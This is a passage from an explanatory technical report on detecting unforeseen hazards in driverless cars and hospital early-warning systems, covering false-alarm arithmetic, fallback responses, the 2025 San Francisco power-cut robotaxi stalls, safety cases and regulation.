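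Newer systems are much faster. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, released in October 2025, generates a short explanation of the driving situation along with a path for the car. Nvidia reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. It also reports up to 12% better planning in difficult cases than a version that generates only the path. Both figures are Nvidia's own, and better planning on selected difficult cases doesn't show that the system can notice a hazard nobody foresaw.

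### Wrong reasons and small objects

A language model's explanation can be wrong even when its answer is right. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o correctly classified a scene with a traffic light on a truck as anomalous, but gave the vehicle's misalignment as the reason. It classified another such truck as normal without mentioning the traffic light. It also accepted a stop sign on a billboard as a useful safety reminder. The images came from a simulator, which may have made the task harder for a model trained mostly on real photographs.

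An explanation can also leave out what determined the answer. Elhafsi and colleagues took two scenes that the language model had misclassified and listed the same objects in a different order, which reversed both classifications. The model's original explanations discussed the objects but not their order, which evidently mattered too. Engineers who read such explanations after an incident could correct the wrong fault.

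*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes tests in which several newer language models gave a confidence score with each classification. Such a score could help a planner decide how hard to brake, but only if engineers first check how often the model is right at each level of confidence, because a model can generate the phrase "90% confident" whether or not it is right 90% of the time.

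A language model also can't reason about an object that is missing from the scene description, and distant objects are easy to miss. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image with a 90-degree view, a box half a metre wide spans fewer than 50 pixels beyond about 10 metres. All the networks in the 2021 comparison used images 224 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole road image to that width would leave the box about six pixels wide at 10 metres. Newer models can process larger images but need more computation to do so.

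*COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of more than 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and drifting plastic bags. Over 10,000 of the labelled hazards are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. A system has to decide when the driver started to react, identify which objects are hazardous and name them. When a driver reacts, there are usually three potential hazards in view and sometimes as many as 18, so detecting everything unusual isn't enough.

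COOOL penalises systems for naming harmless objects as hazards. A system's score for choosing the hazardous objects is the number it gets right divided by the larger of the number of real hazards and the number of objects it names. A system that names the only real hazard along with three harmless objects scores 25%. The overall result is the average of the scores for the three tasks.

The COOOL benchmark is easier than real driving in one respect, because contestants are given boxes around the objects and don't have to find them. AlShami and colleagues describe a simple baseline that picks the box closest to the centre of the image, but they report no scores for it. *2COOOL* (2025), which introduces a follow-up workshop, notes that many of the hazards are typically absent from training data. That is true of most driving data, but pictures of hazards such as kangaroos are common on the internet,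 so a general-purpose model's success on COOOL would be weak evidence about how it handles truly new hazards.

### Using nurses' concern as a signal

If people and machines make different errors, combining their judgments could catch hazards that either would miss alone. For example, software could treat people's reactions as evidence of a hazard. In a traffic break, human drivers slow down behind the police, and a driverless car could take this as a reason for caution even if its software can't interpret the police cars. But human drivers can also be wrong, like those who passed the stopped school bus in Austin.

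Nurses know their patients well, but their worries don't always reach the rest of the team. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that colleagues rarely view nurses' comments in electronic records, which have no equivalent of a coloured note on the front of a paper chart. The CONCERN early-warning system uses these records to estimate how concerned nurses are, since a worried nurse checks a patient more often, at unusual times, and writes more. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* gives the example of a white blood cell count taken at 2 a.m., where the decision to order the test at that hour was itself a strong signal.

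In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) describe a hospital trial of CONCERN, a model they trained on records of 217,166 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would deteriorate within 24 hours. Every hour, CONCERN gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon, which the whole care team can see in the electronic record. They report that it can predict deterioration 42 hours earlier than other leading early-warning systems.

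The trial ran for a year at each of two US health systems, covering four hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 37 units to use CONCERN and 37 to usual care. They analysed 60,893 hospital stays, excluding patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* gives the same main figures as the earlier preprint. In this table, a ratio below 1 means a lower rate or a shorter stay with CONCERN.

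| Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.644 | 0.532–0.778 |
| Length of stay | 0.914 | 0.902–0.926 |
| Sepsis | 0.925 | 0.861–0.993 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 1.249 | 1.093–1.426 |

The group with CONCERN had 181 deaths in 33,024 stays (5.5 per thousand), and the usual-care group had 265 in 27,869 (9.5 per thousand). The headline reduction in length of stay is 11.2%, but a ratio of 0.914 means a reduction of 8.6%, so the two figures presumably come from different calculations.

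The death figures need careful interpretation because the analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event. A patient who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care apparently counted as a transfer, not a death. Transfers rose by about 25% with CONCERN, which could have removed some deaths from the count. Comparing all deaths, including those that followed another serious event, would show how much this affected the result.

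The extra transfers probably included both patients who received intensive care in time and patients who didn't need it. Liu, who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, found the results impressive but advised hospitals to increase intensive-care capacity before adopting such a system.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the retrospective studies of nurses' worry. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes the original plan, a three-phase comparison over time, which the researchers replaced with random assignment before the trial began. But patients moved between units with and without CONCERN, so the researchers attributed each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. This could blur the difference between the groups. Staff also knew whether they were using the system.

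The trial doesn't show whether CONCERN is better than other warning systems, because it compared CONCERN only with usual care. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) say it is uncertain how different kinds of hospital surveillance compare in their effects on patients.

CONCERN may also work less well in hospitals with different habits, since its signal depends on what nurses normally do. The two health systems in the trial had also supplied the data for developing and checking the model. If a hospital began requiring a blood test for every patient at 2 a.m., this would be a concept shift, because the entry in the record would look the same but no longer indicate worry.

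## What should a system do with a warning, and how is its safety argued?

A CONCERN alert goes to nurses and doctors, who can examine the patient before they act. A driverless car may have only seconds to respond, and nobody aboard can check whether the alarm is real. Most of its alarms will be false, so the car needs responses that cause little harm or disruption even when they are frequent.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

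Suppose a camera delivers 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar frames. The detector then flags 1,800 familiar frames an hour, or about 180,000 in 100 hours of driving. If one two-second hazard occurs in that time, it fills 20 frames, and a detector that catches 40% of them raises 8 true flags. Any given flag therefore has roughly a 1 in 22,500 chance of being right.

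A hazard usually lasts longer than one frame, so the software can wait for several flags before it raises an alarm. Suppose it divides the drive into two-second windows of 20 frames, and the hazard exactly fills one window. If every frame were an independent trial, the binomial formula would give these results:

| Flags needed in a window | False alarms in 100 hours | Chance of catching the hazard | Share of alarms that are real |
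|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 115,000 |
| 6 | 59 | 87% | 1 in 69 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 58% | About half |

Real frames are far from independent. Suppose the detector flags every frame when the sun is low, which is 5% of the time, and no other familiar frame. It still flags 5% of familiar frames, but those frames completely fill 9,000 windows, so every rule in the table raises 9,000 false alarms. Misses can cluster in the same way. A detector that flags every frame of 40% of hazards and no frame of the others will catch 40% of hazards under any of these rules. Real detectors fall between fully independent and fully clustered errors, so engineers have to measure false alarms on whole drives instead of calculating them from single frames.

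Waiting also uses up distance. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres in a two-second window.

As in the traffic break example, easing off can be worthwhile even if the chance of a hazard is only about 0.1%. In general, if a needless response does harm B, and failing to respond to a real hazard does harm H, responding is worthwhile when the chance of a hazard is above B / (B + H). On the same scale, where hitting debris does 1,000 units of harm, needless hard braking might do 100 because the car behind may hit the vehicle. Hard braking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a hazard is above about 9%. In the table, an alarm after six flags is right 1.5% of the time, which justifies easing off but not hard braking, while an alarm after eight flags justifies both.

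The car can therefore respond gently to weak evidence and more strongly as the evidence grows. But the calculation depends on how common hazards are, and engineers can only guess that for hazards nobody has foreseen.

Needless braking is a hazard. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites a study in which 58% of the automated-car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure doesn't show how many of the cars had braked without good reason. However, federal regulators investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

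The same paper describes a false alarm that led to a crash. In October 2021 a diagnostic check meant to make a Pony.ai test car safer apparently flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location. In response, the automated driving system shut down while the car was moving, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

### Choosing a response

The main responses each have their own risks.

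| Response | What it gains | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Time to look again and a shorter stopping distance | Faster traffic may hit the car from behind |
| Widen the margins around objects | Room for an object to move unexpectedly | The car may move closer to something else |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Behaviour that engineers can check more thoroughly | The controller may rely on the same faulty sensor data |
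| Stop | The car no longer drives into anything | It may block a rail crossing, a freeway lane or an ambulance |
| Ask a remote person | Human judgement of the context | The answer may be late or wrong |
| Treat the conditions as outside the ODD and end the trip | No further exposure to those conditions | The way out may lead through the hazard |

Slowing down shortens a car's stopping distance more than proportionally, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car with speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a stops in a distance of v × t + v² / (2a). With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it needs 43 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but only 13 metres from 10 metres per second.

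The formula can also serve as the rule for a simpler controller. A complex planner drives the car while a small, separate program checks that the free distance ahead is longer than the stopping distance. If it isn't, the program takes over and brakes. Engineers can test such a program, or even prove it correct, much more easily than a neural network. The proof holds only if the measured free distance is correct, so it offers no protection against a beam that no sensor detects. Hodge and colleagues review a more general version of this controller, which calculates the states a system could reach over the next few moments and hands control to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe.

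Some newer systems devise a fallback on the spot. One, FORTRESS, uses general-purpose models to propose a response. It treats the response as safe if it isn't close to a known failure, so an unforeseen failure would pass the check.

When a self-driving car can't continue, it should reach a stable state that engineers call a minimal risk condition, which in practice usually means standing still. How risky that is depends on where the car stops. A car stopped in a fast freeway lane is an obstacle that other drivers don't expect, and a car stopped beside a wildfire leaves its passengers near the fire. The Cruise car in San Francisco should have stayed where it stopped after hitting the pedestrian instead of pulling over. Some other machines have no safe equivalent of standing still. An aircraft that loses sight of the runway has to climb and try again, a ventilator has to keep the patient breathing,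 and a surgical robot that freezes may leave an instrument in the tissue.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes first ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks early in its deployment out of caution, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

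Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars encountered dark signals from about noon without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the Commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

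According to the SFCTA, at least three of the stalled cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

Each car's request was reasonable on its own, but the requests had a common cause. If 829 cars each needed help 1% of the time, independently of one another, about eight would need it at any moment, and there would almost never be more than 20. But a power cut can cause hundreds to request help within minutes.

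Queues also get worse suddenly. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 140 a minute. At 120 requests a minute, nobody waits long, but at 160 the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes over four minutes to reach an assistant. The real figures are unknown, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car.

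Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the cars' software was also part of the problem, because it had no good option when no answer came. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

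Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as having a power cut so that cars there ask less often. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, told a federal safety forum that in some places or at some times the car should "trust its opinion and proceed" without a reply.

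That makes sense at a dark traffic light, where the car can follow a safe rule without outside help. It would be a bad general policy, because cars request help when their assessment of a scene may be wrong. A safer design gives each kind of request its own default. A car at a dark signal could proceed as at a four-way stop after, say, 20 seconds, while a car that may have a person underneath it should stay still until it receives an answer. Company staff also need to monitor the rate of alarms across the fleet, since a sudden rise is evidence that something unusual is happening.

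Extra remote staff would help with power cuts but not with every shared failure, because cars can't reach them when mobile networks are down. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage also disrupted mobile networks, and raises the prospect of hundreds of stopped robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. Even a quick response may not be enough. Some Zoox robotaxis got stuck at a police scene in Las Vegas for about 10 minutes despite remote help.

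### Looking for hazards that nobody has listed

Engineers use hazard analysis to try to find such problems before release. With traditional methods, they start with a part and work out what happens if it breaks. These methods are less suited to accidents in which every part works as designed, such as when Waymo cars acted as if they were blocking a stopped school bus.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses that people want to prevent. The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and organisations. For every command in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe in four ways. This is how the method could apply to a remote assistant's confirmation that a car may proceed:

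| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The car waits at a dark signal and blocks an ambulance |
| Somebody gives it when it is unsafe | The assistant in Austin said that a school bus had no active signals, and the car drove past it |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Hundreds of requests delay the answer |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The car acts on a confirmation after a pedestrian has stepped out |

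The analysts then look for ways each could happen. If they asked why an answer might come too late, they would probably think of a power cut. But if their diagram shows one car and one assistant, they may never consider a queue. STPA prompts people to think of hazards that a list of broken parts would miss, but it doesn't guarantee that they will think of them.

Under ISO 21448, engineers identify triggering conditions, such as low sun or a half-hidden sign, that could cause hazardous behaviour. They change the design or restrict the system's use, then test whether the known hazardous scenarios have become safe. To find unknown hazardous scenarios, they drive on varied roads, vary simulated scenarios at random and study reports from the field. Each one they find becomes a known hazardous scenario that they can work on. A Good-Turing estimate can indicate how likely the next surprise is to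 be of a new kind.

The search therefore continues after release. Companies can log every event that contradicts a design assumption, even if it causes no harm. Under UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, developers attach measurements called safety performance indicators to their claims. If a developer claims that cars almost never drive past a stopped school bus, the indicator might be the number of passes per 1,000 stopped buses. If that rate rose, the developer would know the claim was false, even if no one had yet been hurt. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault in a similar way.

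### The detector's place in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600 sets out what such an argument should cover for an autonomous vehicle. It lists hazards and pitfalls, and developers must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, deals more closely with the trained components, including how developers derive safety requirements for them, choose and check the data, and monitor the components in use.

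Hodge and colleagues explain how OOD detection can support a safety case throughout development:

| Stage | Use of OOD detection | What the argument gains |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Set the limits of the ODD and a measurable target for the detector | A requirement that testers can check |
| Data | Search for gaps and for examples that don't belong | Evidence that the data match the ODD |
| Training and testing | Find inputs within the ODD that the model handles badly | Reasons to collect more data or narrow the ODD |
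| Operation | Raise alarms and track gradual changes | Evidence that the original assumptions still hold |

The table's last row covers two tasks. A detector may need to respond within a fraction of a second when the lights fail in a warehouse, while a farm robot's monitor may need weeks of data to show that the crops look different from those in training. After a gradual change, engineers may need to retrain the model and the detector and revise the safety case.

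The detector itself needs assurance. If it uses the driving network's features, it takes little extra computation, but a fault in those features can affect both the driving and the warning. A separate detector is more independent, though it needs more computing power and may still be trained on the same data. Running time also matters, but Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report it and even fewer consider the worst case. If a detector takes 50 milliseconds on average but occasionally takes a second, a car at 108 km/h will sometimes travel 30 metres before the warning arrives.

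They also criticise papers that treat "in distribution" as if it meant "safe". A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work normally under black ones, and an alarm about the ceiling would only slow it down and make its operators distrust it. They prefer a detector that considers only features relevant to the task. This would cut false alarms, but developers would have to decide in advance what is relevant, and one who had never heard of a ceiling collapsing might exclude ceilings.

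In a safety case, a claim such as "the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar objects" needs to specify which objects it covers. The argument is stronger if it doesn't depend on the detector, for instance because the car always keeps enough distance to stop for anything solid. The detector is then a second layer of protection, and a miss isn't necessarily fatal.

### What regulators require

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, record safety data and keep monitoring performance after release. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human. A summary of the March 2026 UN session, published on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs,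 notes that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits hazards that nobody can list in advance, but it makes safety depend on how well auditors can judge a safety argument.

The UN has two texts, a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, as EU members do, and a technical regulation for a wider group that includes the United States and China. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a UN official quoted by CTV News expected January 2027. The later date fits the first text better, because the United Nations (2026) notified its parties on 30 July and they have six months to object. The EU has also had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, though these initially covered only small series.

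US federal regulators don't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Voting for the UN technical regulation commits the United States to consider it for national law, but not to adopt it.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that a manufacturer must meet before its driverless cars carry passengers. The manufacturer must prepare a safety case and drive 50,000 test miles at each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. At the US rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 0.04 injuries in 50,000 miles, so the test miles can reveal only gross faults and the argument for safety has to rest mainly on the safety case.

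Several of the rules are relevant to what happened during the power cut, although the DMV had been drafting them since 2024. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. People who drive cars remotely need a permit, but Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that remote assistants, who only advise the car, need just a driver's licence.

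The rules also require companies to report "immobilizations", including whether several cars stopped at once. A stop counts only if the car is in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 1,500 of the stops during the power cut ended when the car drove on, so they wouldn't count, even if they had delayed an ambulance. The Public Utilities Commission's two-minute measure captures such delays better.

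Aviation guidance addresses unfamiliar inputs more explicitly. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the EU Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they have established the model's performance. Distribution matters because each measurement can be within its permitted range even when the combination never appeared in training.

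### Do operating restrictions contain the problem?

When a fault can't be fixed yet, a company or regulator can restrict where and when the system operates, as Waymo did after the flood in April 2026 and California's DMV did with freeways that November. Before the new rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now limit the number of cars, restrict the areas, types of road, hours or weather in which they drive, or require a person in the car.

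Supporters can argue that restricting the system is prudent because engineers may need months to understand a fault, and a restriction reduces people's exposure in the meantime. It may also protect against hazards that nobody has listed. For example, a ban on freeways keeps driverless cars away from every freeway hazard but lets them work on city streets, where they can usually stop more safely.

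Critics can reply that each restriction covers only the kind of incident that has already happened. A car that has to avoid floods, closed lanes and traffic breaks is no better prepared for a new kind of hazard, and road crews also work on city streets. A narrow restriction also needs good information. A car can avoid closed lanes only if somebody knows which lanes are closed, and an unplanned closure may not be on any map. According to CBS News, the DMV said that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action.

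Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends largely on how broad the restriction is. Broad limits on speed, road type or fleet size work without a complete list of hazards, but they reduce the service more. They also only reduce exposure to hazards. In August 2023 Cruise agreed to halve its fleet after a series of incidents. Less than two months later, one of the remaining cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Halving the fleet roughly halves the expected number of such events but doesn't make any single car safer.

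Regulators also have to decide when to lift a restriction, and the evidence for that is hard to collect. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. Suppose the old software entered a closed lane once per 100,000 freeway miles. By the rule of three, the new software would need about 300,000 miles without such an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. Waymo says it will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who can stop a car from entering a closed lane and record that the software was about to do so. Those tests can show whether Waymo has fixed the faults the DMV listed, but for other faults the regulator still has to rely on the wider safety case and on monitoring after the cars return.
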